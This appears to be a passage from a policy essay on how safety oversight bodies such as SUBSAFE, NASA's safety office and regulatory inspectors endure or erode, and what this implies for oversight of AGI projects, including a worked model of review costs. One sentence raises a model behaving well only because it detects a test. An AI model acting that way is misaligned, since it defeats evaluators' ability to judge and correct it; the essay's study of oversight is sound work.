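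Two checks with little outside protection disappeared quickly. OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months, and Anthropic removed its pledge to pause. By contrast, the AEC's expert committee, which Congress wrote into law in 1957, still exists half a century after the AEC ended. Inspectors general recovered their access to FBI records because Congress changed the law, but in 2025 Congress did not stop the president from firing many of them.

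Studies of ordinary companies give the claim some support. *Do Businesses Take Compliance Systems Seriously?* (Parker and Nielsen, 2006) surveyed 999 of the 2,500 largest Australian businesses about their systems for obeying competition and consumer law. It looked for features such as a compliance officer with real influence, oversight by the board, regular evaluation, and a reporting line outside ordinary management. It concluded that companies had mostly adopted such systems in a "partial, symbolic and half-hearted" way, but that the regulator's enforcement action improved them.

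In earlier interviews, lawyers said that cost-conscious clients usually wanted training sessions and did not ask for audits. The companies had reason to expect little scrutiny, since in 2003–2004 the regulator investigated 634 of the 48,724 complaints and inquiries it received and took 20 to court. The survey relied on companies' own answers, which may have been too favorable, and a company with a well-designed compliance system can still break the law.

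Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined whether organizations keep their promises to regulate themselves, using data on US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the promises without being explicitly threatened with sanctions. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement based on deterrence.

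Close inspection seems to make a company's promise more reliable, but a promise made under threat may be hollow, so outside pressure may not always help. These results favor voluntary agreements like the White House Accord, but no federal agency checks whether the companies keep to it.

Bad publicity may be a poor substitute for inspection. *To what extent do third parties influence business compliance?* also uses data from 999 large Australian businesses. These businesses worried a lot about how customers, shareholders, employees and business partners would react if they broke the law, but the study found little evidence that this worry changed their behavior. The perceived risk of complaints did affect their behavior. An AI developer might therefore respond more to employees who can complain to a regulator than to general public alarm.

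SUBSAFE is the hardest case for the claim, since it has lasted more than 60 years without any obvious outside body protecting it from the Navy's leaders. One likely reason is that hardly anyone in the Navy would gain from losing a submarine, and many of the people responsible for a submarine go on its sea trials. A chief executive who wanted to misuse an AGI project, however, would gain from weakening its safety unit.

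An outside defender must also have different goals from the leaders. The congressional committee that endorsed the AEC's evasive letter on reactor accidents wanted the same thing as the AEC's leaders.

### Do checks grow after a disaster and weaken as people forget?

Disasters led to stronger safety oversight in three of the cases. The Navy created SUBSAFE after the Thresher sank, NASA created its safety office after Challenger, and Congress tightened the rules for Boeing's reviewers after the MAX crashes. By 2003, however, NASA's safety staff depended on the programs again.

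Most of the recent setbacks don't fit the idea that safety functions weaken as people forget a disaster. The Trump administration cut the civil rights office because it disagreed with what the office did. OpenAI divided up its Preparedness team's work within two weeks of discovering the attack on Hugging Face, although it denies that it disbanded the team. The Navy, on the other hand, set up its independent safety and quality office in 1985, when no certified submarine had sunk.

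Even at NASA, forgetting may not be the best explanation for managers' complacency. If every shuttle flight had carried a one-in-25 risk of disaster, the 24 flights before Challenger's last would still have had a 38 percent chance of all returning safely. Managers could have become complacent just by reading too much into a short run of good results, while budgets shrank and the flight schedule grew.

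A check may also weaken for good reasons. The FAA let Boeing issue final aircraft certificates again in 2026, after comparing Boeing's results with its own for eight months. This could be a sensible response to evidence or the start of another decline in oversight, and it will take years to tell which.

Promises made after a failure deserve some suspicion. Short and Toffel found that industrial facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to carry out their commitments to regulate themselves. The finding may not apply to AI companies, but it is a reason to check whether OpenAI completes the safety framework revision it promised in August 2026.

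### What nine cases cannot show

Most of these cases are well known because of an accident, a lawsuit or a leak. Suppose that 90 organizations rely on advisers and ten require a safety unit's signature. Each organization faces one serious danger, and both arrangements prevent nine disasters out of ten. The first group will have nine disasters and the second will have one. Someone who studied only the accident reports might conclude that signatures work much better, although the two arrangements work equally well.

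Many successes could be missing from the record. If a safety chief privately talks her boss out of a bad launch, or he never proposes it because he knows she would object, historians will have nothing to find.

Research on many firms avoids part of this problem. *Compliance Management Systems* (2021) reviews research on the procedures companies use to comply with the law. It finds that firms with certain types of system have fewer violations and better risk management, but that the effects are "rather modest". Managers' attitudes, the organization's culture and its information technology matter too. As with the studies of internal audit, careful firms may be more likely to adopt such systems, which could explain some of the difference. Research on everyday violations may also be a poor guide to an event that happens once or never.

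The nine cases aren't independent of one another. The Columbia investigators took much of their remedy from the Navy, and the same administration weakened both the civil rights office and the inspectors general. All nine are American, so we can learn little from them about countries with different courts, labor laws or parliaments.

Finally, most of the hazards were easier to understand than those of AGI. An inspector who rejects a submarine's weld can point to a standard that the shipyard accepts. Shuttle foam in 2003 and reactor cooling in 1971 are closer comparisons, because engineers did not fully understand the danger. Later tests suggested that the reactor critics had been too pessimistic. A safety unit judging a new kind of AI would overestimate some risks and underestimate others, and it would also have to consider that a model might behave well only because it detects a test.

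### The cost of being able to stop

Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, argues that a theory of reliable organizations has to cover two kinds of error. An organization can go ahead when it should have stopped, as NASA did with Challenger, or stop when it should have gone ahead. Requiring another approval makes the first error less likely and the second more likely.

In an invented example, a project proposes 100 training runs a year, two of which are dangerous. Each reviewer approves 20 percent of dangerous runs and refuses 5 percent of safe ones. Their mistakes are independent, and a run goes ahead only if every reviewer signs.

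| Signatures required | Dangerous runs approved per year | Safe runs wrongly refused per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.40 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 14.0 |

Adding a second signature delays about 15 more safe runs for each additional dangerous run it stops, and adding a third delays 69. If half of each reviewer's misses have a shared cause, as in the earlier example of AI reviewers, these numbers rise to 26 and 224. A project might accept even 224 delays to prevent a catastrophe, but it would be foolish to accept that many to catch a minor software fault.

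A reviewer's incentives can make this worse. Everyone will know she was responsible if she approves a run that does harm, but probably nobody will find out if she refuses a safe run that would have sped up medical research. President Trump's complaint that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission is too cautious is partly about this bias, and it would be a fair complaint about any regulator that nobody holds responsible for delays.

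Delay also does more harm when there is a rival. Suppose a project is six months ahead and pauses for four three-week reviews a year that its rival skips. If the two otherwise move at the same speed, the lead would disappear in a little over two years. A one-month lead would be gone by the end of the second review. If the rival is also more reckless, the reviews could leave the world less safe, which was Anthropic's argument for dropping its pledge. A sole developer doesn't have this problem, though its delays still postpone whatever good the technology would do.

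Emergencies need a separate rule. If hackers are exploiting a flaw in the project's servers, the engineers can't wait for a committee. One person on duty could approve a repair alone, provided the approval expires after 48 hours and auditors receive a copy at once. Leaders would be tempted to call ordinary deadlines emergencies. The FBI sent many exigent letters citing emergencies that did not exist, so auditors would have to check every use of the exception.
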